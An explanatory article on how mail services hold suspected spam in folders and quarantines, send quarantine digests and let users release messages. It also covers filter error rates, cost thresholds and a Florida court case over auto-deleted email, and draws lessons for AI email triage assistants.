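# Spam folders and quarantine digests as a model for inspectable AI email triage

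## What happens to an email that a filter or an AI assistant sets aside

A spam filter keeps apparent junk email out of the inbox. Because every filter makes mistakes, the large mail services have since about 2000 kept much of the suspected junk for a while, so that someone can look through it and recover legitimate messages. The kept messages go either to a spam folder (also called a junk folder) in the recipient's own mailbox or to a quarantine, a separate store run by an organization's mail system.

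AI assistants now make similar decisions about ordinary mail. AI triage is the use of an AI model to decide which messages a person sees, in what order and in what form. An email agent is an AI system that can act on the mailbox, for example by archiving messages, deleting them or drafting replies. When such a system hides the wrong message, it does the same harm as a spam filter that makes that mistake, because the person misses something they needed to know and has no reason to suspect it. Mail services have dealt with this problem for a quarter of a century, so their methods are a useful example for anyone designing an assistant or deciding whether to trust one.

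### One message and where it can end up

Suppose a clinic emails a patient to move an appointment. The clinic has just changed its booking software, so the message comes from an address the patient has never seen, and it looks a lot like advertising.

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), the set of rules that mail servers use to exchange messages, lets the patient's server refuse the clinic's message on arrival and reply with an error code. Google's list of Gmail replies includes a 550 error, which means that the message "is likely unsolicited email" and that Gmail has blocked it. (Codes that begin with 4 mark temporary problems, and the sending server can try again later.) The patient sees none of this. Only the clinic can fix the problem, by correcting its settings and resending the message or by phoning the patient. If the booking software sends its error reports to an address that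 nobody reads, the clinic won't learn of the refusal either.

If the server accepts the message instead, IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires it to protect the message against crashes and disk failures until it has passed the message on or deliberately discarded it. If delivery fails after the server has accepted the message, the server must normally notify the sender.

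The exception for "deliberately discarded" mail means that a server can accept the clinic's message, drop it and tell no one. The draft concedes that practice permits this but calls it "extremely dangerous" and reserves it for mail that is almost certainly fraudulent, risky or otherwise inappropriate. Providers still do this. *Fighting Junk Email*, an undated Microsoft help page, describes a rule in Outlook.com that deletes some suspected spam outright and puts the rest in the junk folder. If the clinic's message is deleted this way, the clinic will believe the patient has it, and the patient won't know it was sent.

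A message in the spam folder is easier to recover, because the patient can open it, read it and move it back to the inbox. According to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, Gmail permanently deletes spam after 30 days, and a search covers the spam folder only if the user changes it from "All Mail" to "Mail & Spam & Trash". A patient who searches for the clinic's name without changing that setting won't find the message, even if it is still in the spam folder.

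At a workplace, the message may go to quarantine, where access depends on the filter's verdict, the category it gives the message. Under Microsoft's documented defaults for business mail, recipients can view, delete or release (deliver to the inbox) messages classified as bulk mail, spam or phishing. Only administrators can see malware, "high confidence phishing" and anything that the organization's own mail rules have quarantined. Administrators can loosen or tighten these defaults. For example, they can let recipients see a message and request its release, which an administrator must approve.

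The table sets out the possible ends, with Microsoft's defaults for the quarantine rows.

| Where the message ends | Who can see it there | Who can undo the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Recipient | Recipient, by marking it as junk |
| Spam folder | Recipient | Recipient, until the service deletes it |
| Quarantine, as spam or bulk mail | Recipient and administrator | Either of them, until it expires |
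| Quarantine, as malware or high-confidence phishing | Administrator | Administrator, until it expires |
| Refusal | Sender, who gets an error message | Sender, by fixing the cause and sending again |
| Silent deletion | Nobody | Nobody |

Nobody outside the providers can easily tell how much mail they refuse, how much they delete and how much they file in the junk folder. Microsoft says it keeps nearly 4.5 billion junk messages a day from Outlook.com users, but it doesn't break that total down. The breakdown matters because a recipient who regularly checks the junk folder and finds no mistakes has learned nothing about the messages that never reached it.

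### Two errors and two rates

Spam filters are designed to detect spam, so a "positive" is a message that the filter classifies as spam. A false positive is a wanted message that the filter classified as spam, like the clinic's. A false negative is an unwanted message that the filter let into the inbox.

Two different figures describe the false positives, and people often confuse them. Take an invented month in which a mailbox receives 1,000 wanted messages and 3,000 unwanted ones:

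| | Held | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Unwanted | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Total | 2,710 | 1,290 | 4,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of all wanted messages that the filter treated as unwanted. Here it is 10 out of 1,000, so 1 percent of the recipient's real mail goes missing. Those same 10 messages make up about 0.37 percent of the 2,710 messages in the held pile, so the recipient must look through about 270 pieces of junk for each wanted message they recover. A company selling this filter could truthfully advertise that 99.6 percent of what it holds is junk, even though one in every hundred wanted messages is missing from the inbox.

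The share of wanted mail in the held pile can also change when the filter has not. Fawcett's paper *"In vivo" spam filtering* cites one user's month-long trial in which spam made up between 32 and 90 percent of the day's mail. If the filter from the example ran on that mailbox, wrongly holding 1 percent of wanted mail and catching 90 percent of spam, about 2.3 percent of the held pile would be wanted mail on the lightest spam day and about 0.12 percent on the heaviest. The number of rescues per hundred held messages is therefore a poor guide to a filter's quality unless one also knows how much spam was coming in.

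Fawcett argues that a false positive is usually far worse than a false negative, which only slightly irritates the reader. How much worse depends on where the filter sends the message. If the server deletes it permanently, an important message may vanish "without a trace". The error is much more tolerable if the message goes to a folder that a person can scan later. Fawcett also reports an objection from Ken Schneider, the technology chief of the filtering company Brightmail: once a filter catches even a little legitimate mail, its users have to start reviewing the spam folder and lose much of the filter's benefit. Both points hold. The folder reduces the harm from false positives only for people who check it, and they wanted the filter to save them that work.

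### Where the spam folder came from

Free webmail services began to offer separate folders for bulk mail around 2000. Pascale (2000), in *Beware the spam blockers*, a trade-press article for catalog companies carried in full by Multichannel Merchant, counted at least three: Yahoo, Hotmail and Netaddress. In the article, Yahoo Mail producer Lisa Pollock dated the SpamGuard filter to November 1999 and said Yahoo had built it because customers asked for it. ClickZ's *Yahoo! Rolls Out New Anti-Spam Features* puts the launch in December. Users could tell Yahoo from early on when they thought the filter had misdirected a message, according to Chief Marketer's *Yahoo! Launches Anti-Spam Feature*.

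Microsoft (2000) announced Hotmail's version, Inbox Protector, on March 9, 2000, with a Bulk Mail folder and a way for each user to override the sorting. Microsoft's *E-mail* (2001), a support note, describes a crude "typical" setting that passed a message to the inbox if the user's address was on the "To" or "CC" line, or if the sender was in the user's address book. A year later the company was promoting an improved Junk Mail Filter, which users still had to switch on, according to Microsoft's *MSN Takes on Spammers and Offers New Features* (2001).

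According to Multichannel Merchant, these early filters already let users choose whether suspect mail went to the folder or straight to the trash. In the same article, David Wahl, a marketer at the novelties firm Archie McPhee, saw little point in the folder because people would have to read through it anyway. He was partly right, but a person can skim a pile of probable junk once a week, or open the folder only when an expected message doesn't arrive. Later, in *Spam filtering bcps*, a thread on a network operators' mailing list, one operator defended silently dropping spam by saying the error rate was below one in a million, but was considering a quarantine "much like Yahoo! Mail" to calm users' worries.

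People could also lose mail without a filter. *Spam* (Fallows, 2003), a report for the Pew Internet & American Life Project, drew on a June 2003 telephone survey of 2,200 American adults. Only 37 percent of people with a personal email account applied filters of their own to it, and about 55 percent of personal email users said it was sometimes hard to get to the messages they wanted to read. Among email users, 86 percent said they usually deleted spam as soon as they saw it.

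Fallows also used more than 4,000 personal accounts that people sent in at a consumer group's invitation, so they lean toward the aggrieved. Pew Research Center's *Spam* quotes several. One business owner received over 50 junk messages for each real inquiry and was sure of having lost customers that way, "but I'll never know". Another writer's husband was taking part in a medical study, and the couple feared deleting the nurse's messages about treatments along with the junk. In the survey, 40 percent of those who called spam a big problem worried about filtering out important mail by accident, and 20 percent said this had happened to them, compared with 14 percent of everyone else. A filter's mistakes have to be compared with those of hurried people deleting junk by hand, who kept no count of their mistakes.

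Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) reports that by early 2007, 71 percent of email users relied on filters from their provider or employer. The share of users who called spam a big problem had fallen from 25 to 18 percent, even though more people said their spam was increasing. Filters only partly explain the drop, since pornographic spam, the kind people hated most, had also declined. Trust in email did not recover, with 55 percent saying spam had made them less trusting of it, compared with 52 percent in 2003.

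### What AI triage does to a message

An AI assistant usually works on mail that has already passed the spam filter. Suppose the clinic's message has got through. The assistant can do four kinds of thing with it:

- rank it, which puts it above or below other mail in the inbox;
- summarize it, which gives the patient a line or two to read in place of the full text;
- archive or ignore it: archiving takes the message out of the inbox but keeps it in the mailbox, while ignoring leaves it where it is and omits it from whatever list of urgent items or tasks the assistant produces;
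- delete it.

Ranking, summarizing and ignoring all leave the original in the inbox. A patient who still scrolls through the whole inbox will come across the message, but one who has come to rely on the assistant's summary or task list will not, and has no separate folder to check. A summary can also be true but leave out the important detail, such as "the clinic sent appointment information" when the date has changed.

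Archiving removes the original from the inbox but keeps it retrievable. In Gmail, an ordinary search of "All Mail" finds archived messages, provided the patient knows there is something to search for. Unlike the spam folder, the archive mixes the clinic's message with everything the patient archived on purpose, and unless the assistant labels the messages it archives, the patient can't tell which ones they are. Deletion is the most dangerous of the four. At best, the message goes to the trash, which Gmail leaves out of ordinary searches and empties after 30 days.

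A spam filter fails when it holds mail that the recipient wanted. An AI assistant can set aside a lot of wanted mail, such as newsletters and receipts, and still do what its user hoped. Its serious failure is wrongly ignored mail, meaning messages that needed a reply or a task but that it treated as noise.

To give an assistant's users the kind of protection that a spam folder offers, a designer has to take five steps:

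1. Hold the message somewhere recoverable instead of destroying it.
2. List what the system has set aside, apart from everything else in the mailbox.
3. Get people to look at the list, because a pile that nobody opens rescues nothing.
4. Release a message to the inbox when the recipient finds one that belongs there.
5. Measure how many messages the system wrongly set aside, including the ones that nobody found.

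## Choosing what to hold, what to delete and for how long

A provider that holds suspected junk has to choose where each message goes, who can open it and when to delete it. Google and Microsoft both sort messages by the filter's confidence that they are junk and by how much harm they could do if opened.

### Sorting by confidence and danger

The Microsoft 365 filter scores each message for how likely it is to be spam. According to Microsoft, a score of 5 or 6 means "spam", and 7, 8 or 9 means "high confidence spam". Newsletters and other bulk mail get a separate score, the "bulk complaint level". Phishing, which is mail that impersonates someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money, has its own verdict, which also has a high-confidence version.

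Microsoft publishes a default treatment for each verdict and two stricter sets of recommended settings, called Standard and Strict:

| Verdict | Default | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mail | Spam folder | Spam folder | Quarantine |
| Spam | Spam folder | Spam folder | Quarantine |
| High-confidence spam | Spam folder | Quarantine | Quarantine |
| Phishing | Spam folder | Quarantine | Quarantine |
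| High-confidence phishing | Quarantine, administrators only | Quarantine, administrators only | Quarantine, administrators only |
| Malware | Quarantine, administrators only | Quarantine, administrators only | Quarantine, administrators only |

(Phishing has an exception. If an administrator creates a new spam policy in Microsoft's web portal, it starts with quarantine.)

Suppose the clinic's message about the moved appointment goes to the patient's work address and scores a 5. The default settings send it to the spam folder, while Strict keeps it out of the mailbox entirely. Strict also lowers the bulk complaint level at which the filter acts from 7 to 5, so it catches more newsletters and keeps those out of the mailbox too.

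Microsoft doesn't let recipients release high-confidence phishing messages from quarantine themselves, even if their administrator would allow it. That makes sense, because people who believe a phishing message are the most likely to want it back.

Under all three settings, Microsoft refuses some mail outright, including messages with certain types of attachment and forged messages when the owner of the imitated domain has published an instruction to reject them. Administrators can choose silent deletion for ordinary spam, but it isn't the default for any verdict.

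Google Workspace, the equivalent service, has simpler defaults. According to Google's *Add custom spam filters to Gmail*, spam goes to the recipient's spam folder unless an administrator chooses to send it to quarantine. Google's *Advanced phishing and malware protection* says that, by default, Gmail delivers suspicious mail that may well be genuine to the inbox with a warning banner. Examples include an encrypted attachment from an untrusted sender and an outside message that carries an employee's name. The banner appears only in Gmail's web version, so people who read their mail in another company's app don't see the warning.

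Gmail rejects messages that contain known viruses, according to Google's *Anti-virus scanning attachments*, while Microsoft holds them for an administrator. If Gmail finds the virus only after delivery, it leaves the message in the inbox but doesn't let the recipient download the attachment. The recipient can still read the text, which is often enough to tell whether the message was real.

Microsoft's "zero-hour auto purge", which is on by default, also lets the filter change how it treats spam and phishing that has already reached a mailbox. A message that someone saw in the inbox in the morning may have been moved by the afternoon.

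### How long held mail lasts

The retention periods are short, and most of them end in permanent deletion:

| Where the message is | Default retention period | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail spam folder | 30 days | Permanent deletion |
| Google Workspace quarantine | 30 days | Permanent deletion |
| Microsoft 365 spam folder | 30 days | Deletion, with recovery possible |
| Microsoft 365 quarantine, spam and phishing | 15 days (30 under Standard and Strict) | Permanent deletion |
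| Microsoft 365 quarantine, malware | 30 days | Permanent deletion |

An organization that uses Google Vault, a separate archive, can keep a second copy of messages for longer by setting a longer period there, according to Google's *Set up email quarantine*. The figure for Microsoft's spam folder comes from Microsoft's *Default Retention Policy in Exchange Online*. Exchange, the mail system inside Microsoft 365, applies this policy to new users automatically, but administrators can change it.

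Quarantined malware used to expire after 15 days as well. Microsoft extended the period to 30 days because customers wanted more time to review quarantined messages, according to a company notice republished by the technology site Petri. A retention period has to be longer than the longest gap between two checks. With a 15-day quarantine, someone who takes three weeks' leave loses whatever the filter held in the first six days. Administrators can set the period for spam as low as one day, in which case anyone who doesn't read work mail at the weekend loses messages quarantined on Saturday before seeing them.

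### What a lost message costs

The usual argument for holding mail compares the costs of the filter's two errors. Say that a spam message in the inbox costs 1 unit, which is roughly the bother of deleting it, and that a false positive costs λ units (the Greek letter lambda). If the filter puts the probability that a message is spam at p, then delivering it costs p on average and withholding it costs λ(1 − p). Withholding is cheaper when

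p > λ / (1 + λ)

Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues suggested values of λ for different treatments of suspected spam in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a 2000 workshop paper. If the system deletes what it blocks, they thought 999 reasonable, because most users would find losing a real message unacceptable. The filter should then act only when it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the message is spam. If the system returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, λ falls to 9 and the threshold to 90 percent. If the filter only flags messages and leaves them in the mailbox, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent.

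A spam folder falls somewhere between flagging and deletion. Suppose that its λ is 9, and take another invented month with 1,000 wanted messages and 3,000 spam messages. The filter sorts the most suspicious mail into three groups:

- near-certain spam: 2,000 spam messages and 1 wanted one;
- probable spam: 490 spam messages and 10 wanted ones;
- doubtful mail: 200 spam messages and 50 wanted ones.

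Everything else goes to the inbox, including 310 spam messages that the filter didn't flag. The designer has to choose how many of the groups to withhold.

| What the filter withholds | Wanted messages withheld | Spam delivered | Cost if held (λ = 9) | Cost if deleted (λ = 999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Near-certain spam | 1 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 1,999 |
| Near-certain and probable spam | 11 | 510 | 609 | 11,499 |
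| All three groups | 61 | 310 | 859 | 61,249 |

If withheld messages go to a folder, the best choice is to withhold the first two groups, but if they are deleted, it is best to withhold only the first and let 1,000 spam messages through. A designer who switches from holding to deleting without changing the threshold incurs a loss of 11,499 units, almost four times the loss with no filter. Anyone who lets an email agent delete the kinds of message it used to archive could make the same mistake.

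The formula also helps explain why providers treat dangerous mail differently. A missed phishing message can do far more harm than a missed advertisement, and λ falls as that harm rises. If missing a phishing message is 100 times as harmful as missing an advertisement, and losing a real message is still 999 times as harmful, λ drops to about 10. The filter should then act when the probability of phishing reaches about 91 percent.

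In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tried these values on a real filter, which used the words in a message to estimate the probability that it was spam. The test messages were 2,412 posts from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages. In its best configurations, the filter caught about 83 percent of the spam at λ = 1, 78 percent at λ = 9 and 63 percent at λ = 999.

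The last of these results was fragile. The collection contained only 481 spam messages, so wrongly deleting a single post, at 999 units, carried a larger penalty than letting in all the spam. The filter beat having no filter only when it looked at exactly 300 words and reduced each word to its base form. Without that reduction, even its best version had more than four times the penalty of no filter, which works out at two wrongly deleted posts in 2,412. The researchers concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted what it blocked, and that it needed "additional safety nets". Modern filters are much better, although posts to a linguistics list are easier to tell from spam than ordinary mail is. Even with a better filter, one or two wrong deletions can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of correct ones under this weighting.

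All this depends on λ, which nobody in these studies measured. Fawcett found that researchers had chosen their values ad hoc. The programmer Paul Graham counted the words in wanted mail twice, which in effect made a false positive twice as bad as a missed spam, though he also wrote that false positives seemed "more like bugs" than a measure of performance. The organizers of a 2003 data-mining contest allowed a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent and gave no reason. Fawcett thought the filter should let the person receiving the mail set the ratio, because only that person knows how bad a mistake would be. A single ratio is still a simplification, because even for one person, losing a court order is much worse than losing a shop receipt.

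The formula gives the best threshold only if the filter's probabilities are accurate, so that mail rated 99.9 percent likely to be spam is spam 999 times in 1,000. The proportion of spam in a mailbox varies so much that a filter whose estimates were accurate last month may be overconfident now.

Ken Schneider objects that a few false positives are enough to make people review the folder, and the table leaves out that work. If the filter holds the first two groups, the folder contains 2,501 messages. If the recipient looks at all of them, and each look takes as much effort as deleting a spam message from the inbox, the total is 609 + 2,501 = 3,110 units. That is slightly more than with no filter, so Schneider is right. If a glance at a line in a list takes a tenth of that effort, the total is about 859 units and the folder is still well worth having. The benefit of a folder therefore depends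 heavily on how quickly a person can skim it.

The effort of reviewing is also the best argument for deleting some spam. If the system deletes near-certain spam and holds only probable spam, the recipient has 500 messages to skim instead of 2,501. With these numbers, deletion is worthwhile only if glancing at a held message takes more than about half the effort of dealing with spam in the inbox, which seems high for a list of subject lines.

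A designer who sets a loose threshold because messages only go to the folder is assuming that recipients check it. A wrongly held message that nobody finds before it expires is as lost as a deleted one. If recipients find only half of their wrongly held mail, the average λ is 504, halfway between 9 and 999, and the threshold goes back up to 99.8 percent.

A new filter has no track record from which to estimate any of this. Broadcom's *Anti-Spam best practice settings* advises organizations new to its filter to start by tagging or quarantining what it detects, so they can see how it works on their own mail. This is sensible advice for an email agent too.

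### The case for refusing mail

Some providers think messages shouldn't be held at all. Tiger Technologies, a small hosting company, doesn't use spam folders by default, and its *Is there a “spam folder” that contains the spam I’ve received?* makes a good case against them. A spam folder saves time only if its owner rarely looks at it, but then a real message can vanish into what the company calls a "black hole", and neither the sender nor the recipient knows that nobody read it. Tiger Technologies therefore either delivers a message to the inbox or refuses it. The sender of a refused message learns at once that it didn't arrive and can try another way.

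This shows the error to whoever can best fix it, such as the clinic, which can phone the patient, and nobody has to skim anything.

Refusal works only if the filter is cautious. Tiger Technologies says that if it refused the borderline mail that other companies file as spam, it would constantly return real messages. It delivers that mail instead, so its customers presumably delete more junk by hand. It also never blocks an address the customer has written to, a simple and sensible rule that any AI assistant could copy. The rule wouldn't protect the clinic's message, though, because the patient has never written to the new booking system.

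Tiger Technologies says it gets fewer than one report of a wrongly blocked message per million messages it blocks. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because a mistake is counted only if the sender reads the error message and reaches the customer some other way, and the customer then complains to the company. Automated senders often won't read the error message. The figure also isn't a false-positive rate, because it is a share of blocked mail rather than of legitimate mail.

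A mail server also has to refuse a message while the sending server is still connected. Spammers forge their return addresses, so a server that accepts a message and sends a failure notice later will often send it to a stranger. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes these misdirected notices, known as backscatter, as a form of spam. It cites an experiment by Cormack and Lynam with six open-source filters and about 49,000 messages, in which the filters could catch 98 percent of spam but misclassified nearly all the backscatter. The scheme Androutsopoulos and colleagues had in mind, in which the filter returns a blocked message with a request to send it again, would also produce backscatter. Google Workspace's quarantine can too, if an administrator blocks a forged message days later and chooses to send a rejection notice.

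An AI assistant that works on delivered mail can't refuse anything, because the server has already accepted the message.

### A law firm that deleted its suspected spam

The Florida District Court of Appeal, in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), considered the case of a law firm that had chosen to delete spam automatically. The firm, Odom & Barlow, represented a utility in a dispute over the compulsory purchase of land. In March 2014 the trial judge ordered the utility to pay the other side's legal fees, and the court clerk emailed the order to the addresses the lawyers had given. Odom & Barlow said it didn't receive a copy until the time to appeal had run out. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure* cites a local newspaper's report that as much as $1 million was at stake.

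The firm had installed its own mail server in 2011. About two months later, someone set the built-in filter to delete suspected spam permanently without telling the recipient. William Hankins, the firm's computer consultant, testified that he had warned Richard Barlow, a partner, that the filter was very unreliable and would catch real mail. Hankins recommended paying an outside company to do the filtering, but Barlow didn't want to spend the money. Another expert, James Todd, told the court that a client who insisted on such a setup would first have to sign a waiver.

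Nobody could prove what had happened to the order. The clerk's records showed that the firm's server had accepted the email without an error. The firm had no records to check, because it kept no backups and had switched off the server's logs to save disk space. Stephen Reyes, a consultant who searched the server and five workstations, found no trace of the message and could say only that the server had more likely than not received it. Hankins thought it possible that the filter had deleted the message.

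The utility asked the trial judge to issue the order again so that it could appeal. Florida's rules allow this relief for "excusable neglect", which can include clerical errors and "a system gone awry". The judge refused, and the appeals court upheld the decision. It held that the judge could reasonably find that the firm had knowingly chosen "a defective email system without any safeguards or oversight" to save money, and that such a choice is not excusable.

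A spam folder might have kept the order, but someone would still have had to look there. The court cited an earlier federal decision that a lawyer whose settings had sent a court's emails to spam had no excuse either. It also expected lawyers to check the docket, the court's public list of filings and orders, without waiting for an email. The opposing firm had a paralegal do this every three weeks, and the court found that Odom & Barlow would have discovered the order in time to appeal if it had done the same.

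## Listing held mail and letting people get it back

People don't see quarantined messages while reading their other mail, so many quarantine systems send each recipient a quarantine digest, a periodic email that lists the messages held for them. If the patient's employer uses Microsoft's Strict settings, the digest may be the patient's only sign that the clinic's message exists.

### What a digest contains

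Vanderbilt University's *Microsoft Office 365 changes to notification messages regarding quarantined emails in VUmailguard* includes a digest from October 2019 that lists three webinar mailings. Each entry shows the sender's address, subject, date and time, and has two links labeled "Block Sender" and "Review". Current digests look much the same, with minor differences between products.

The sender usually appears as an email address. This is safer than a display name, which anyone can set to "Your bank", but criminals can forge addresses too. The reader also may not recognize a genuine address, such as that of the clinic's new booking company. Senders can write anything they like in the subject line.

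The time listed for a held message can mislead readers. Microsoft lists when the filter quarantined the message, in Coordinated Universal Time, which is four or five hours ahead of New York. University of Hawaii's *Proofpoint*, a help page about the university's filter, describes a digest that lists when the sender sent the message. The two times can be far apart if a filter removes a message after delivering it.

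Many digests don't give a verdict for each message. Microsoft's entries have only the sender, subject and date. The reader has to follow a "Review message" link to the quarantine page to find out why the filter held a message. That page also shows when the message will expire. The Hawaii digest has one table for spam and another for "low priority" mail such as newsletters, invitations and announcements. The university suggests reviewing the low-priority mail more carefully, because people differ about which of it they want. Separating the two is a good idea because it directs the reader's attention to the mail the filter is least able to classify.

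Digests differ most in the links they offer. The security company Trend Micro lets administrators include links that deliver a message, preview it, or approve or block its sender or the sender's whole domain. Rocco and Jeon, who work for the email security company Sublime, describe a digest that only lets the recipient ask for a message's release.

| Digest | Details of each message | Links it can offer |
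|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Sender, subject, time quarantined | Review, release or request release, block sender |
| Trend Micro | Sender, recipient, subject, time quarantined | Preview, deliver, approve or block sender or domain |
| Proofpoint at the University of Hawaii | Sender, subject, time sent, in separate tables for spam and low-priority mail | Release, add sender to safe list |
| Sublime | Sender, subject, time | Request release |

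The sender and subject line are enough for readers to recognize mail they are expecting and to dismiss most advertising. A patient with an appointment next week will probably notice "Your appointment has changed", even beside an unfamiliar address. But the sender and subject line can't show that a message is genuine, because a criminal can write the same subject line, and they are little help with an unexpected message called "Update" or "Following up".

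Rocco and Jeon consider the sender, subject and time "enough to recognize what they're missing". In their examples, a meeting invitation and a supplier's reply that never arrived, the user already knows that something is missing, but a digest also has to work for people who don't.

A preview helps people judge doubtful messages. Microsoft's quarantine page shows the body of a message with every link disabled, or as plain text, so a patient can read a new appointment time without releasing the message. Trend Micro puts the preview one click from the digest and lets the reader show or hide images. There is less reason to hide the text in an AI assistant's list of ignored mail, where most of the messages are harmless, and quoting a line from each would make the list much easier to judge.

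### How often to send it and what to leave out

Microsoft lets administrators send digests every four hours, daily or weekly. The filtering service described in the help page *Quarantine Digest*, which IT contractors run for their customers, offers hourly or daily digests and a choice of weekdays. The University of Hawaii sends its digests every day, starting at 7:00 a.m.

The retention period keeps running while the recipient waits for the next digest. If the filter quarantines a message just after a weekly digest goes out, the recipient doesn't hear of it for seven days, which leaves eight of the 15 days that Microsoft keeps spam by default. Handsontek's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, a repost of a Microsoft notice about a change in 2023, shows that administrators could previously choose intervals of up to 15 days and that the default was three. With the longest interval, the first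 notice of a message could arrive on the day it expired. The change made daily digests the default.

Even a daily digest is too slow for some mail. If a filter holds a clinic's message moving an appointment from Thursday to Wednesday morning, and the next digest arrives on Wednesday afternoon, the patient can recover the message but has already missed the appointment.

More frequent digests have a drawback too. In *Microsoft 365 Quarantine Notification*, a request on Microsoft's customer forum for more control over the schedule, one administrator complained in August 2025 that the number of notices was "almost to the SPAM level". University of Houston's *Do I need to do anything with the Quarantine Digest email messages* (2013) tells people they can delete the digest each day. That's reasonable for someone who isn't missing any mail, but people who make a habit of it will also delete the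 digest that lists the clinic's message.

Sublime lets administrators set different digest schedules for different groups. Rocco and Jeon suggest frequent digests for executives and weekly ones for field staff. Seniority seems a poor guide, because a field worker may depend on a message about tomorrow's shift. A better guide would be how quickly the mail goes out of date.

Sublime and the service in *Quarantine Digest* send no digest when they have no new messages to list. This avoids a pointless email, but the recipient can't tell whether the filter held nothing, an administrator turned the digests off or the digest went missing. An occasional message confirming that the filter held nothing would make this clear without adding much clutter.

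Trend Micro lists at most 100 messages in a digest. The invented mailbox from earlier, where the filter held 2,501 messages in a month, would average about 83 a day, which is within that limit. A weekly digest would leave out about 484 of roughly 584 messages. Trend Micro also gives the total number of new messages, so a careful reader can tell that the list is incomplete and follow the link to the full quarantine.

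Searching the full quarantine can miss messages. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*, the search box on the quarantine page covers only the results the page has loaded, which is 100 messages until the user scrolls to the bottom to load more. A search by subject also needs the entire subject line, according to Microsoft's instructions for recipients. A patient who types "appointment" won't find "Your appointment has changed", even if it is at the top of the list.

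Designers also have to decide whether to list dangerous mail. *Quarantine Digest* recommends listing every verdict, because separate safeguards already stop people from releasing harmful messages. This is the better default because a recipient who sees that the filter held a supplier's invoice as malware can phone the supplier, even if they can't open the message.

According to Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations*, quarantine notices are off by default for malware and high-confidence phishing. Administrators can turn them on without letting recipients release the messages. Recipients can then see that a message exists and view its headers, the technical lines that record where it came from, but can't do anything else with it.

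### From the digest to the inbox

If the patient finds the clinic's message in the digest and wants it back, the Microsoft rules that apply to the filter's verdict may let them release it directly or request its release, but never both.

With direct release, the patient clicks "Release" and the message goes to the inbox. The quarantine page first shows a box with an option to report the message as having no threats, but one click in the digest releases it immediately.

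A release request takes longer:

1. The patient clicks "Request release", and Microsoft marks the message "Release requested".
2. Microsoft alerts the organization's administrators. By default the alert goes to everyone with full administrative rights, though an organization can choose other recipients.
3. An administrator examines the message and approves or denies the request.
4. If the administrator approves it, Microsoft delivers the message.

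Microsoft's description of the release request doesn't mention a place to give a reason, although the administrator often needs to know the reason. The filter has already assessed the message's contents and origin, but a patient could add, for example, that the clinic has just changed its booking software. Some organizations that use the service described in *Quarantine Digest* send release requests to a help desk, where each request automatically opens a ticket in which the recipient can explain.

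Administrators can lose track of a few release requests among thousands of held messages. OPSWAT's *Quarantine reports*, documentation for another email filter, describes a separate report for administrators that lists only the messages that someone has asked to have released.

Before delivery, a system can scan the message again. OPSWAT offers recipients three ways to get a message back, if the administrator permits them:

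- a full rescan, which repeats every check, in case updated scanners now accept the message;
- a malware-only rescan, which skips the spam check and delivers a cleaned copy if the scan finds nothing harmful;
- delivery of the original, which may still contain whatever made it dangerous.

The malware-only rescan suits an ordinary false positive like the clinic's message. It lets the patient decide whether the mail is wanted, while the software still checks whether it is safe. A full rescan might repeat the mistake, and delivering the original would rely entirely on the patient's judgment.

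Releasing a message for one recipient shouldn't release it for everyone who received it. Sublime restores messages separately for each user. According to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Defender for Office 365* (2025), a repost of a company notice, Microsoft planned a similar change for January and February 2026 that would require administrators to release messages user by user. Separate release makes sense for a newsletter that only one employee wants. It means more work when the filter has wrongly held a notice to all staff, although Sublime lets administrators release messages in bulk.

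A released message can still fail to reach the inbox. Microsoft warns that another company's security product may catch it again or strip out part of it, and that one of the recipient's inbox rules may move or delete it. An organization's mail rules can also send it back to quarantine. Administrators can run a "message trace", a search of delivery records, to find out what happened. Any system that offers release should check that the message has reached the inbox before it reports success.

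Releasing a message is different from correcting the filter. On Microsoft's quarantine page, recipients can separately release a message, report it as having no threats, and add its sender to their personal Safe Senders list. Releasing the message affects only that message. By reporting it, recipients tell Microsoft that the filter may have made a mistake, and adding the sender to the list affects how the filter treats future mail from that sender.

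An email agent should keep these choices separate too. Someone who retrieves one newsletter because it mentions a friend may not want every future issue in the inbox.

### Who may release what

Microsoft's defaults are looser than the settings it recommends in *How to configure quarantine permissions and policies*. The table compares both with the rules in *Quarantine Digest*.

| Verdict | Microsoft default | Microsoft recommendation | *Quarantine Digest* |
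|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletters and other bulk mail | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |
| Spam | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |
| Impersonation of a person | Recipient | Not specified | Recipient |
| Phishing | Recipient | Administrator, at the recipient's request | Administrator |
| High-confidence phishing | Administrator | Administrator | No separate verdict |
| Malware | Administrator | Administrator | Administrator |

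Sublime requires a security analyst or administrator to approve every release, whatever the verdict. Rocco and Jeon argue that most organizations otherwise have two bad options. They can let recipients release mail with one click, in which case the security team loses control over what comes back, or they can send no digests and get a help desk ticket for every missing message.

The argument is strong for phishing but much weaker for newsletters and ordinary spam. An administrator cannot know whether an employee wants a particular newsletter, and every review delays the message. Reviews also reduce employees' privacy, since an administrator may have to read a message about someone's medical appointment. It makes sense for recipients to decide about unwanted mail and administrators to decide about dangerous mail, as they do in most of the table.

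The entry for impersonation is harder to justify. A message made to look as if it came from the chief executive is dangerous because employees believe it, yet both products let them release it from quarantine.

Organizations have tightened these rules, and sometimes loosened them again. Vanderbilt University told staff and students that from October 15, 2019, Microsoft would no longer let them release messages from the digest. They could still block senders there, but they had to sign in to Microsoft's quarantine website to release a message. Alumni had to ask the university's help desk to release messages for them.

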